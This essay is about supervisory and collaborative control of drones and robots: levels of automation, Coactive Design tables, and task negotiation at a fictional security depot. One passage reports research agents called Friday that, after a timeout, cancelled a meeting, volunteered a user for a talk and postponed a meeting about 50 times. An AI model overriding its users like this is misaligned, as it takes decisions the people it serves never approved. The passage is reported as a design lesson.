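Designers have to think of plays in advance, which is a weakness. No designer is likely to have prepared one for the teenager whose jacket is caught on the wire. The guard could call the closest play, perhaps one to circle and watch, or fly the aircraft by joystick. More plays would cover more situations but give the guard a longer list to remember and search. A play also contains its designer's assumptions. If the designer of the inspection play assumed daylight, the guard may only discover this when the aircraft arrives and films only darkness.

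### Consent and exception

IMPACT's accept button puts it at level 5 on the ten-level scale, called management by consent, where the machine acts only if the person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the machine acts unless the person stops it.

Management by consent is often safer, but it can overload the person. Suppose an intrusion prompts the software to make twelve proposals in two minutes, and the guard needs ten seconds to check each one. Checking them would take the full two minutes and leave no time to look at the intruder. The guard would probably start approving proposals unread, and the approval step would then add delay without making anyone safer.

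Management by exception avoids this queue because the guard has to act only on bad proposals, but the guard must spot each one before the countdown ends. A guard who is on the phone to the police will miss some, and the vehicles will carry them out.

The difference is greater when the link breaks. A vehicle that needs consent can't start a new action until the link returns, but one operating by exception may treat the lack of a veto as permission, even if the guard is pressing the veto button. Because jamming can otherwise turn level 6 into something close to full automation, designers should at least make the software confirm that the link is working before it starts the countdown for any action that matters.

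One system can use both rules. It might launch camera aircraft unless the guard objects, since an unnecessary flight uses little more than battery power, but require the guard's consent before a ground vehicle leaves the fence line. It makes more sense to choose the rule for each action, based on the harm a mistake could do, than to pick one for the whole vehicle.

### Speed, numbers and broken links

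The advantage in speed should be much larger over a slow link than it was in the SUPERMAN laboratory, because software on the vehicle can correct its course many times a second without using the link. Brooks and Sheridan expected this larger advantage but did not test for it.

With a two-second delay and ten corrections, the guard takes 34 seconds to reverse a ground vehicle through a gate by hand. If the guard instead spends four seconds marking a destination beyond the gate, and the software drives as quickly as the guard could on a perfect link (12 seconds), the guard sees the vehicle finish after 4 + 12 + 2 = 18 seconds. With a ten-second delay, driving by hand takes 12 + 10 × 10.2 = 114 seconds, while the supervised run takes 26. Supervision is faster because the delay adds to the total only once, rather than at every correction. This assumes that the software can reverse through a gate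 as well as the guard can, which may not be true in deep mud.

A supervisor can also have all four of the depot's vehicles working at once. Every moving vehicle needs some attention, which limits how many one person can control, and the exact number is disputed. But going from one vehicle to even three or four would matter a great deal to an army that has more drones than trained pilots.

Supervision also works better when the link is lost, one of the promised benefits Brooks and Sheridan listed. If the link fails on the way to the north fence, a supervised aircraft can complete the inspection and bring its pictures home. But the guard can't call it back, which is much harder to accept for a weapon than for a camera aircraft.

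Finally, supporters argue that leaving routine control to software frees the supervisor's attention for working out what is happening. A guard who is busy keeping a camera steady has less time to wonder why alarms went off on opposite sides of the depot within a minute of each other. The software can hold the camera still, but the guard may be the only one who knows that a delivery is due at half past two or that the north sensor has been faulty since Monday.

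Supervision can also make a guard's intent easy to read, which partly answers the argument that direct control does this better. A logged instruction such as "inspect north fence, avoid the houses" records what the guard wanted, while a log of joystick movements shows only how the guard moved the vehicle. An investigator would still need the software's records to understand every turn the software made.

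### Is supervision only monitoring?

Critics reply that a supervisor mostly watches screens, and that people are bad at this. They have a point about how much of the shift is spent watching. If a night shift brings six alarms and the guard spends three minutes on each, choosing plays and correcting routes, the guard does 18 minutes of active work in eight hours.

But those 18 minutes largely determine what the vehicles do. How long a function lasts doesn't determine how much it matters, and four of Sheridan's five functions involve something other than monitoring. The objection does apply to some jobs called supervision. If head office fixes the patrol routes and gives the guard only a stop button, the guard has almost nothing to plan, teach or learn. A guard who can choose the plays and rewrite the standing plan has a different job, even if both guards spend most of the night looking at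 the same map.

The SUPERMAN experiments offer a little evidence about boredom. People complained of fatigue and boredom during the manual runs, so the experimenters gave them breaks. They made no such complaints during the supervised runs, which went back to back. Brooks and Sheridan had not set out to measure this and noticed it only afterwards. The tasks were also short and often gave people something to do, so they are a poor guide to eight quiet hours at a depot. A bored supervisor may still take over too late, and listing the other functions does not prevent that.

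### An F-22 pilot and one drone

In early October 2026, an F-22 fighter pilot directed a YFQ-44A Fury in flight. Anduril makes the Fury, an uncrewed jet, for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing drones to fly with crewed fighters. The F-22 has one seat, so its pilot could hardly fly a second jet by hand.

The Air Force's announcement describes the pilot as a quarterback "issuing high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A" (quoted in D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Software on the drone interpreted the directives and carried them out, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). The pilot still flew the F-22 and decided what the drone should do, while the software took over the drone's manoeuvres and its part in some simulated combat.

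Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Pairs F-22 Fighter with MQ-20 Combat Drone* describes an earlier drill in which an F-22 directed an MQ-20 Avenger, another uncrewed jet, through waypoints, a combat air patrol and an engagement with an airborne threat. A waypoint specifies where the drone should go, while an order to patrol, much like a play, leaves more of the flying to the software. An order to engage a threat may also leave the software some tactical choices.

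The October test was an advance on the summer flights, in which crewed fighters flew alongside the new drones without controlling them. But it involved one pilot and one drone, so it provides little evidence about a pilot's workload with several drones. The combat was also simulated, so the test did not settle who would authorise a real shot. That question is becoming pressing because the Fury had its first live-fire test in July, and Stassis reports that the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready drones of this kind by 2032.

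### The formation flight

Several of the Air Force's new drones flew in formation on 26 October, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026), which attributes the account to Shield AI, the maker of the Hivemind software that flew the aircraft. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the drones also practised tactics against enemy aircraft beyond visual range.

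Keeping aircraft apart takes much more work as their number grows, since four aircraft make six pairs that must not collide and eight make 28. If software handles the spacing in a formation, a supervisor can give one order to the whole group. People presumably still chose the test's goals and airspace and could end it, as in any test flight. A successful formation flight doesn't show whether a pilot in combat would keep those tasks, or could track the group's actions closely enough to interrupt them.

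### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon wants to extend supervision to mixed fleets on land, at sea and in the air. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched a $100 million competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The software they are seeking is meant to take a commander's intent, expressed through speech, text or touch, and turn it into instructions for machines.

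In remarks quoted by Defense One (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the warfare group, asked for software that lets people state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. The software would then work out how to use the vehicles to meet them. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants any service member to be able to give such orders, without a specially trained remote pilot for each machine.

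In its November update, relayed in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department says the programme puts "the operator at the center of autonomous operations". By the loop test, this operator is a supervisor. The department also promises a lighter workload, but it will publish the competition's results only when the competition ends, so the lighter workload is still a goal.

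Donovan wanted to avoid menus and programming, which would rule out SUPERMAN's buttons and perhaps some of IMPACT's. Plain language is easier to learn, and it lets a supervisor ask for something that no designer put on a list, but people leave things out. If the guard says "watch the north fence until the truck leaves", the software may have to guess which truck, and what to do if it never leaves. A play would make the guard specify these details. The best arrangement may be to let the guard speak freely, then have the software show its interpretation on the map as a proposed play, with the vehicle, the route and the finishing time, before anything moves.

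## The case for a collaborator who shares tasks with the machine

Suppose the guard says "watch the north fence until the truck leaves" when there are two trucks in the yard. Software that can't tell which one the guard means could ask. A supervisor normally starts every exchange with the machine, either by giving an instruction or by stepping in. In a collaboration the machine can start one too, and the person's answer is part of the work. Each also adjusts to the other. The aircraft might circle again because the guard can't make out a shape, and the guard might put off a phone call because the aircraft has only four minutes of battery left.

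Supporters of collaboration point out that software can often do nearly all of a job and then get stuck on one small part because it lacks a single fact. A collaborator can just supply that fact, while a supervisor has to notice the problem, work out what caused it and perhaps take over the driving.

### A robot that asks questions

In *Collaborative Control*, Fong (1999) proposed a model of remote driving in which the human would no longer always be in charge. The robot would work "as a peer" and send the person requests. Its software would treat the person as a limited and imprecise source of information, like other unreliable parts of the system.

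*Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, describes a robot that detects tall grass ahead while crossing open ground. Its software can't determine whether the grass is dangerous, so it might ask a person. Without help, the robot may stop or take a long detour. A person who sees one camera image can probably tell it to carry on, and the robot can still do all the driving.

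In this system, a person controlled two small wheeled robots from a handheld computer. *Multi-robot remote driving with collaborative control* (Fong, Grange and colleagues, 2001) lists all of the dialogue's message types, of which there were about thirty. The person could send driving and camera commands and ask two questions, one about the robot's condition and one about its progress. The robot could ask eleven, including "Can I drive through?" and "Is this a rock?" The person answered with yes, no or a number.

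Several parts of the robot's software could generate questions at once, so a separate program managed the queue. Each question carried a priority, an expiry time and a minimum score for the user's accuracy and expertise. The program compared these with the user's profile and delivered the most urgent suitable question. In the published settings, novices scored 30 for accuracy and experts 100. "Can I drive through?" required 50, so the program would not send it to a novice. A request to switch off the collision safeguards required 100, while anyone could answer a request to come and free the stalled motors.

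The robot could also try to solve the problem itself if nobody answered, but after some safety stops it stayed where it was until the person replied. Fong and colleagues considered this flexibility perhaps the greatest benefit of their model, because the robot could use human perception and judgment without depending on a prompt reply. The robot could also modify the person's advice if following it would be unsafe, although the person still set the overall strategy.

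In one demonstration, the researchers put a cardboard cat in front of a robot in an office. Its sonar detected an obstacle, and the robot stopped, sent a picture and asked whether it could drive through. When the person said yes, the robot drove through.

Another demonstration closely resembled the depot's fence alarm. In *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) had one operator use two robots to watch for intruders in an unfamiliar building. A stationary robot compared successive camera images, and when something moved it sent the operator a picture with a box around the movement and asked, "Is this an intruder?" If the answer was yes, the robot would follow. The researchers suggest that a robot that got no answer might reasonably follow the suspect anyway until told to stop, but they don't report trying this. It would turn the question into management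 by exception, with the familiar danger that the robot would treat a broken link as permission, though that may be acceptable if it only follows and films.

### Eight people and their patience

In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) watched eight volunteers each drive one robot around a cluttered laboratory for about an hour. The experimenters triggered some of the robot's questions with false sensor readings and secretly used a remote emergency stop to stall its motors. They also kept asking the volunteers to explain their actions.

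The best evidence for collaboration was a small case in which two volunteers found a way to get the robot through narrow openings. They had noticed that it asked "Can I drive through?" in tight spots, so they sent it toward a doorway, waited for the question and said yes. The other volunteers never got the robot through tight passages, and its software couldn't manage them unassisted.

The questions also helped novices understand what was wrong with the robot. Experts found them useful for keeping track of the system but got tired of answering. One volunteer was driving the robot through a narrow passage when the simulated temperature rose, and he received three questions in quick succession. He answered the first two, only complained about the third, and then ignored the robot until it refused to move without an answer. Battery voltage dips when this kind of robot turns on the spot, so the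 robot repeatedly asked about low power. One volunteer compared these messages to spam and began to ignore the blinking light that announced a question.

When the robot asked for a new temperature limit, two volunteers set it as high as they could, one of them explicitly to avoid further interruptions. A third raised it only slightly and expected another question later. All three answers were valid, but the two highest more or less disabled the safeguard. Other volunteers were concentrating on driving and didn't answer questions before they expired.

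A designer therefore has to account for the time each question takes from the guard. Suppose an answer has a one in ten chance of saving the aircraft a 60-second detour, for an expected saving of six seconds. If the guard needs ten seconds to read the question and reply, the aircraft should probably take the detour, especially on a busy night, when the guard's time is worth more than the aircraft's.

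The study had no comparison group and measured neither speed nor workload, so it can't show that collaborative control is better than joystick driving. Fong and colleagues said their evidence didn't guarantee a benefit in every case, and they called for controlled experiments like those researchers have since run on other human-machine teams.

### What levels of automation leave out

In collaborative control, help mostly goes from the person to the robot, to make up for the robot's weaknesses. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues wanted designers to consider help in both directions. Designers using their method, Coactive Design, start with what the person and the machine need from each other, and only then consider how much the machine should do by itself.

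This puts them at odds with the ten-level scale. *Coactive Design*, an early statement of the idea by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, separates two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to do something without help, and self-directedness is the freedom to do it without outside control. The paper argues that the ten levels focus on self-directedness. If the depot moves its aircraft from level 4 to level 7, the software no longer needs the guard's permission to act, but it is no better at telling a person from a deer.

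A scale also encourages designers to treat work as a fixed quantity that they can share out. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, a fuller account under the same title, reply that assigning tasks leaves out the coordination between them. They cite the linguist Herbert Clark's observation that playing a piece solo and playing it in a duet involve different processes, even if the notes are the same. Suppose that, for the fence alarm, the aircraft is assigned to fly and the guard to identify the shape. The aircraft then has to do more than reach the fence, because the guard can't identify the shape unless the flight path keeps the camera on it, at a useful angle, for long enough.

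The criticism is fair for anyone who tries to design a team from a level number. It is less fair to Parasuraman and colleagues, whose four stages at least show which parts of a task the machine does. Levels are also still a good way to record permissions. A security manager who wants no ground vehicle to leave the fence line without approval must specify level 5 or lower for that action, and stating the level is more direct than analyzing mutual dependence.

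Coactive Design calls a dependence hard when one party lacks something the task requires, and soft when help would only make the work faster or more reliable. If the aircraft's software can't identify the warm shape, it has a hard dependence on the guard. If the guard mentions that fog is coming in from the east and the aircraft takes a lower route, the dependence is soft, because the aircraft would probably have got there anyway.

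Soft dependence blurs the boundary between collaborator and supervisor. A strict test, that neither side can finish alone, covers only hard dependence. Much of collaborative control would fail that test, since the robots in the grass and the office could sometimes have carried on without an answer. It seems more sensible to call someone a collaborator when the design gives the machine a regular use for their contribution, even if the machine can manage, though badly, without it. Johnson and colleagues go further and suggest that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle soft dependence. This is plausible, but they base it on their own observations and give no measurements.

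### Observability, predictability and directability

To support either kind of dependence, Johnson and colleagues set three requirements, each of which applies to both the person and the machine.

Observability means that each party can see what it needs to know about the other's condition and the shared task. The guard needs to see the aircraft's battery level and what its camera is pointing at. The aircraft's software needs some sign of whether the guard has opened its question, because it receives no reply whether the guard is studying the picture or has left the room.

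Predictability means that each party can plan its actions around what the other will do. A guard who knows the aircraft will circle for four minutes before flying home can use one of those minutes to phone the police. The software can also plan better if the guard usually answers within twenty seconds.

Directability means that each party can influence the other's behaviour. The guard can order the machine to make a second pass from the other side of the hedge. The machine usually influences the guard more gently, for example by warning that the ground vehicle's route floods after rain. Johnson and colleagues count a warning as direction because it is meant to change what someone does.

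Designers aim for enough of each requirement to support the dependences they have chosen to build in. More isn't always better, since an aircraft that reported every gust would be highly observable but also very annoying. To find those dependences, designers need a table.

### An interdependence table for the fence alarm

An interdependence table breaks a job into subtasks and records what each party could contribute. The full version considers several possible teams, each led by a different party, and uses four colours to grade how well each party could perform or support a subtask. A simpler version is enough for the depot, where the guard is at a desk and the available machines are one aircraft and one ground vehicle near the gate.

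| Subtask | Can do it | Can help | Can't do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a camera to the north fence | Aircraft; guard, by joystick | Ground vehicle, if the aircraft is charging | None |
| Find the warm shape | Aircraft | Guard, by pointing out the gap in the hedge | Ground vehicle, from the gate |
| Keep the shape in view | Aircraft | Guard, by tapping the shape if the camera loses it | Ground vehicle, from the gate |
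| Tell a person from a deer | Guard, with a clear picture | Aircraft, by circling for a second angle | Ground vehicle |
| Choose a response | Guard | Aircraft, by showing which way the person is moving | Ground vehicle |
| Block the way out | Ground vehicle | Aircraft, by tracking the person; guard, by freeing a stuck vehicle | None |

No party appears in the "can do it" column for every row, so none can handle the alarm alone. The fourth row is the most worrying because only the guard can tell a person from a deer, and the guard may be busy. If the guard doesn't answer, the later steps can't start, however well the vehicles drive.

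Based on that row, the aircraft should send a still picture with the shape marked, sound an alert that the guard will notice, and keep circling until the guard replies or the battery runs low. It should not dispatch the ground vehicle in the meantime, because nobody has yet decided that there is an intruder. The depot might also send unanswered questions to a second person at head office, so that the response doesn't depend on the guard alone.

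The table can also show where to spend money, which may not be on a more capable aircraft. Suppose the aircraft takes 60 seconds to reach the fence, and the guard then takes 90 seconds to notice its question. An aircraft that flies 20% faster would save ten seconds. A louder alert that the guard noticed within ten seconds would save 80, and would probably cost much less.

The third row contains a soft dependence. The aircraft can normally follow the shape without help, but the guard could correct it with a tap when the camera switches to a warm rock. Tapping is quick and the feature is easy to build, so the designer should probably include it.

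The table's accuracy depends on judgments that can become outdated. For example, someone has to decide that the software can't tell a person from a deer, but next year's software may do it well. The table also doesn't cover what happens when two parties both try to take a subtask or neither does. Those cases are left to the protocols that people and machines use to trade tasks.

### The Marine Corps project

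The US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory sponsored a research project, Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration, to apply these ideas to a small infantry team. The project aimed to combine aircraft, ground vehicles and Marines in one reconnaissance team. The first design assumed a fire team of four Marines. The vehicles were meant to reduce the Marines' workload, and the team was meant to keep working if it lost a component.

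In the master's thesis *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, Zach (2016), a Marine captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, used interdependence tables to work out what this team would need. Johnson had developed the tables for one person and one machine, so Zach adapted them for several of each. Zach started with worksheets by earlier students, which organised the mission around the six planning steps Marines learn in basic training. Zach then broke each task into the abilities it required, compared who could supply or support each one, and derived requirements for the interface between the Marines and the machines.

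For the mission planning stage, the tables cover six combinations: a Marine alone, an aircraft alone, a ground vehicle alone, a Marine with either vehicle, and all three together. These give the team other ways to do the job when one fails. For example, if a tree canopy hides the ground from the aircraft, a Marine and a ground vehicle might take over the search. Zach calls this resilience and argues that it comes from having many working relationships within the team, whereas conventional robot design would rely on more capable machines.

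Levels of automation still proved useful to a designer committed to Coactive Design. Zach reports Johnson's objection that the ten-level scale doesn't help a designer, but then uses an eight-level scale from spacecraft research to think through a team with many people and machines, apparently because it was a quick way to describe who was in control. Zach expects the system to start a mission at one level and move to others as the situation changes.

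According to Zach, another thesis from the project, by Batson and Wimmer, analysed security threats on 29 templates, and 27 of the templates included a recommendation that the system have semi-autonomous modes. A team that can change how it divides the work may be harder for an enemy to disable, but the enemy can also jam or forge every extra message between its members.

Zach recommended Coactive Design for the rest of the project and suggested that the Marine Corps consider it for later human-machine systems. These are Zach's views, not official policy. The thesis shows that an officer can turn general ideas about teamwork into a list of things for engineers to build, but not that Marines using the resulting system would find the enemy sooner or make fewer mistakes. Zach also left open how many Marines the team should have and how authority should work among the machines. The answers would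 affect who is responsible for a bad decision.

### What designers ask for, and what they forget

A decade later, the many requirements for human-robot teams were scattered across standards, reports and papers. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 of them from 14 sources and sorted them into six broad categories and 21 narrower ones. They then tested the scheme on another 448 requirements from 19 sources, in fields from aviation to healthcare. Of these, 412 fitted one of the narrower categories, and the other 36 fitted only a broad one.

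Only one of the 448 requirements dealt with recovery from failure, three with starting or restarting the system, and four with overriding it or shutting it down. None required software that gives advice to warn the person when a problem is beyond its abilities. Collaborative control depends on such warnings, because a robot can ask for help only if its software detects that it needs help. Another 15 requirements covered safe modes and keeping the robot in a safe state, which makes the gap a little smaller, but someone still has to decide what happens after the robot stops safely.

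Information also flows mainly from machine to person. In the second collection, 56 requirements concerned what a robot should communicate about its data, status or mode, and 14 concerned what information it should receive about the human. None of the 14 came from the defence and security sources. Johnson and colleagues' idea that observability should be mutual has evidently had limited influence on the requirements engineers write.

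The defence sources contributed 58 requirements, and the largest group, 17, concerned control and coordination. Eleven of those dealt with adjusting how much the machine does by itself, and four with stating who is responsible for what. It would be worrying if armies built vehicles that could easily change their level of autonomy but left the person's responsibilities unclear after each change. Counting requirements is a crude measure, though, because one well-written rule about responsibility may do more good than ten vague ones. Most of the sources were Western and in English, and the defence figures come from only two of them.

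Mavridou and colleagues also interviewed five specialists, who questioned the assumption that control always flows from human to robot. A robot may sometimes need to guide a person or briefly take precedence, for instance when time is short. Their comments support the collaborative view, but the taxonomy places shared work at levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, between human-led and robot-led work. Supporters of Coactive Design would object that sharing isn't a midpoint, because a guard and an aircraft can depend heavily on each other whichever of them leads.

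### Is the machine a teammate?

Many supporters of collaboration call the machine a partner or teammate, which some researchers think is a serious mistake. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, of Stanford University, argued in 2007 that robots lack qualities that human teams need from their members, including humanlike mental models and a sense of self. They expected people to distrust such robots and reject them as teammates, and they urged designers to look for other ways to organise people and robots. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued that computers are tools, and that designers should make them powerful and keep them under human control. He thinks that calling them teammates leads designers to imitate people, misleads users about what the machine can do, and obscures human responsibility for it.

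The eight volunteers in the laboratory provide some evidence that the robot can mislead users. One hurried to answer its questions because she assumed they were probably urgent, though some made little difference. Another described the robot as unhappy with the answers it got, when a cautious safeguard was causing its behaviour. A third said that the robot seemed "to decide how to use me". Such mistakes could matter at the depot, where a guard who thinks of the aircraft as a sensible colleague may assume that it would report a stuck camera, even if nobody wrote software to detect one.

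But the experimenters had generally told these volunteers only that the robot might ask questions from time to time. The dialogue alone made people treat the robot as a character, so banning the word "teammate" from manuals won't solve the problem. Changing the robot's messages might do more. "Motors stalled, manual help needed" gives the same facts as "My motors are stalled. Can you come help?" without prompting the user to imagine someone in trouble.

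Supporters reply that their requirements concern coordination and do not imply equal status. Johnson and colleagues say that team members need not be equally capable, as long as each can provide support where its work meets someone else's. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) turns a philosopher's account of how people cooperate into practical design topics, such as how a system should offer and request help. A designer can test whether an aircraft asks for help early enough without deciding whether it has a sense of self. The fence table would also still apply if the word "team" were replaced with "tool" throughout.

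The reply works well for observability and predictability, which a good tool should have anyway, but less well for directability, because a machine that can direct a person or modify their instructions has some authority over the task. The supporters' claims have shifted on this point. In Fong's 1999 proposal, the robot worked as a peer, while the later account of the cardboard cat describes the human and robot as "partners (if not peers)".

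The design itself should therefore address Shneiderman's point about responsibility, whatever people call the machine. If the ground vehicle hits a delivery driver while blocking the way out, a report that "the team" made an error would not identify who was responsible. The designer could add a column to the interdependence table naming who has authority over each subtask and who answers for it. For the subtask of blocking the way out, it might name the guard as able to stop the vehicle, and the security manager as answerable for letting it drive near the public entrance.

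## Negotiated task allocation during a mission

An interdependence table shows who could do each part of a job, but someone still has to choose between them during the mission. When the north fence alarm sounds at 2:11, the guard may be on the phone and the nearest aircraft may have four minutes of battery left, so a division of tasks that made sense at midnight may no longer be a good one.

Designers can let the division of tasks change during a mission in three ways. In adaptable automation the human changes it, and in adaptive automation the machine does. In a mixed-initiative system both take part in the decision, and they may negotiate. In every case somebody needs the power to change the division, which is separate from the power to do the task. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, give the example of landing a drone. The operator might fly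 it down by hand, leave the landing entirely to the autopilot, or use the autopilot but keep the right to disconnect it. Somebody has to choose among these options, and the operator and the software may disagree.

### Letting one side decide

The case for adaptable automation is simpler. The guard knows about the delivery and the faulty sensor, and is never surprised by a change he or she ordered. The log also records who handed over what, which helps if something goes wrong.

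Hussein and Abbass repeat the common complaint that deciding what to delegate is itself work. This work also comes when the operator is busiest. A guard dealing with two alarms and a ringing phone would benefit most from handing over the camera at the moment when he has the least attention to spare for doing it.

A person may also not know that they need help. In *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, Taylor, Brown and Dickson describe the extreme case of a fighter pilot who has lost track of which way is up. They quote US Air Force figures that attribute about a fifth of the service's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000, and 60 deaths, to this kind of disorientation. In its most dangerous form, the pilot feels normal and believes the aircraft is level, so won't ask a computer to level it. A pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn is also unable to ask for help.

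The best argument for adaptive automation is that a computer able to detect when a pilot is in trouble could, in principle, take over tasks and return them afterwards. Taylor and colleagues worked on the British Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project, which built software to estimate how well a pilot was coping, using brain activity, heart rate, gaze, the pilot's use of the controls and the state of the aircraft.

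Aircrew gave this idea only guarded acceptance, and overriding the pilot "proved hard to sell". Their caution seems reasonable, because the software has to guess a person's mental state. If the depot guard stares at the map for twenty seconds without touching anything, the guard may be overwhelmed or may be thinking. If the software wrongly guesses that the guard is overwhelmed, it will take control of the camera just as the guard is about to use it.

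More data doesn't always improve the software's estimate of a person's workload. Hussein and Abbass cite an air traffic control study in which people rated their own performance higher when the software estimated workload from brain signals alone than when it also used information about the task's complexity. It is also hard to set the workload level at which the software should step in. In another study they cite, raising that level sometimes improved people's situation awareness and sometimes just gave them more work.

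A mixed-initiative system is meant to keep the advantages of both. Hussein and Abbass suggest, for instance, that the machine might change the division of tasks only under severe time pressure and leave it to the human otherwise. But such a system has most of the earlier problems and a few new ones. Designers must decide whether the human or the machine has the final say, how to tell the human about a change, and how to return a task to someone who has stopped following it.

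Dialogue also takes time, so Saget and colleagues, who had built a control station for a dozen drones guarding a simulated airbase, planned to adapt its dialogue to how busy the operator was. They proposed a crude but practical measure of workload based on recent commands and alarms. When the operator was less busy, the software would ask them to clear up ambiguities, which builds mutual understanding and keeps the operator awake. During a coordinated intrusion, it would resolve more ambiguities itself. This is probably the right approach, although the software would then be guessing more often during an intrusion, when a mistake could do the most harm.

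### Trading a task at the north fence

The standard model for negotiating task allocation is the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980 for networks of computers that share work. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, a manager announces a task, the other agents bid for it, the manager awards it to the best bidder, and the winner carries it out and reports back. A team that includes a person also needs ways to make a counter-offer and to hand a task back.

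At 2:11 the depot's software announces the task of getting a camera to the north fence within 90 seconds. Each party replies with a penalty score or a refusal. The scores below are invented. Each second of delay counts as one point, and the software adds points for side effects such as draining a low battery.

| Party | Seconds to arrive | Added cost | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 1 | 30 | 40 (low battery) | 70 | Offers |
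| Aircraft 2 | 55 | 5 (leaves the south side unwatched) | 60 | Offers |
| Ground vehicle 1 | 140 | None | None | Refuses: can't arrive in time |
| Ground vehicle 2 | None | None | None | Refuses: battery flat, charging |
| Guard, flying aircraft 1 by joystick | 35 | 40 (low battery) + 105 (guard's attention) | 180 | Available |

A vehicle's reason for refusing affects whether changing the request would help. If the guard decides that a camera that arrives late is better than none, relaxing the deadline would make ground vehicle 1 a candidate again, but it would not make a vehicle with a flat battery available.

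Aircraft 2 has the lowest cost, so the software proposes sending it. The guard counters that aircraft 2 should stay at the south gate, where a delivery truck is standing with its doors open. In the software, this raises the cost of leaving the south side from 5 to 30, which brings aircraft 2's total to 85. Aircraft 1 now has the lowest cost, at 70. Because aircraft 1 can stay for only four minutes, the software proposes that aircraft 2 relieve it once the truck has gone. The guard accepts.

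Aircraft 1 is now committed. Designers can easily leave this step out, but without it both aircraft may fly to the fence, or each may leave the job to the other. The commitment should also have a defined end, for example when the guard releases the aircraft or its battery falls to a set reserve.

At 2:12 aircraft 1 reports that its camera is in place and has found a warm shape that its software can't identify. The guard is the only possible bidder for this new task, so the software skips the auction and sends the request directly to the guard.

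By 2:15 aircraft 1's battery is near its reserve, so it hands the task back. When it does, it should report where the shape was and which way it was moving, so that aircraft 2 can find the shape before aircraft 1 turns for home. People also return tasks, as a teammate did in the team-structure experiment that used the IMPACT control station.

Drones' software can easily produce such bids. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of systems that assign work to drones, lists distance, energy, deadlines, risk and reward as typical factors in a bid. It suggests that language models could explain a bid or request missing information from a neighbouring drone, but that the auction rules should determine which drone gets the task. This seems wise, because a bad bid shouldn't win on the strength of a persuasive explanation.

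A person is a much more awkward bidder. A guard who had to work out a personal cost for every task would spend longer bidding than the aircraft spends flying, so the software has to estimate the figure. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, do this for a household robot called MICoBot. In simplified form:

*cost of asking a person* = *α* × *t* / *p*

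Here *t* is the time the person would need, *α* is the value of a second of the person's time relative to a second of the robot's, and *p* is the chance that the person will agree. The robot's software estimates *p* from the tone of the conversation so far. If the guard needs 10 seconds to identify the shape, *α* is 3 and *p* is 0.9, the cost is about 33. If the guard has been curt with the software and *p* falls to 0.5, the cost rises to 60.

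The formula therefore assigns less work to people who complain. That is probably considerate in a living room, but at the depot it could direct questions away from an irritable guard who is the only person able to answer them.

### Asking the human and keeping a fallback

Some people never reply to a request, even to refuse it. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. It arose with software that their research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each member had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and bid in auctions to decide who would give the next research talk.

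In an early version, a Friday that had passed a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room wondering whether the user was coming. The group then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

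Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single handover, with or without a fixed limit, was too rigid. Their alternative was a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers. A simple one is "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then decide". A longer one might ask the human, postpone the meeting to allow more time for a reply, ask again, and only then decide. The software compares strategies by how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how harmful delay is, and how disruptive it would be to gain more time.

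In an illustrative example, the aircraft's software can decide whether to follow the warm shape or stay at the fence, or it can ask the guard. An immediate decision by the software is worth 6 points. A decision by the guard is worth 10, minus half a point for each second of delay. If the guard answers after *t* seconds, the result is worth 10 − 0.5*t*, which equals 6 when *t* is 8. Asking the guard therefore gives a better result only if the answer comes in less than 8 seconds.

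The software can't know in advance when the answer will come, but this uncertainty alone doesn't justify a deadline. Scerri and colleagues show that if the penalty for delay grows at a steady rate, and the chance of a reply in the next second never changes, a machine that was right to ask should keep waiting. If a guard takes four seconds to reply on average, for example, each second of waiting loses half a point and brings roughly a one in four chance of gaining 4 points, which is worth about 1 point. Waiting is still worthwhile after 20 seconds of silence, because the next second brings the same expected gain and loss, and the software can't recover the points already lost.

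In practice, though, the longer the guard goes without replying, the more likely it is that the room is empty. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the guard is at the desk and will reply in four seconds on average, and a 20% chance that the guard has left and won't reply. After about 5.5 seconds of silence, the two are equally likely. Waiting another second then gains about half a point, half as much as before, and loses the same amount, so the software should stop waiting and decide.

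| Time the software waits before deciding | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 6.00 |
| 5.5 seconds | 6.65 |
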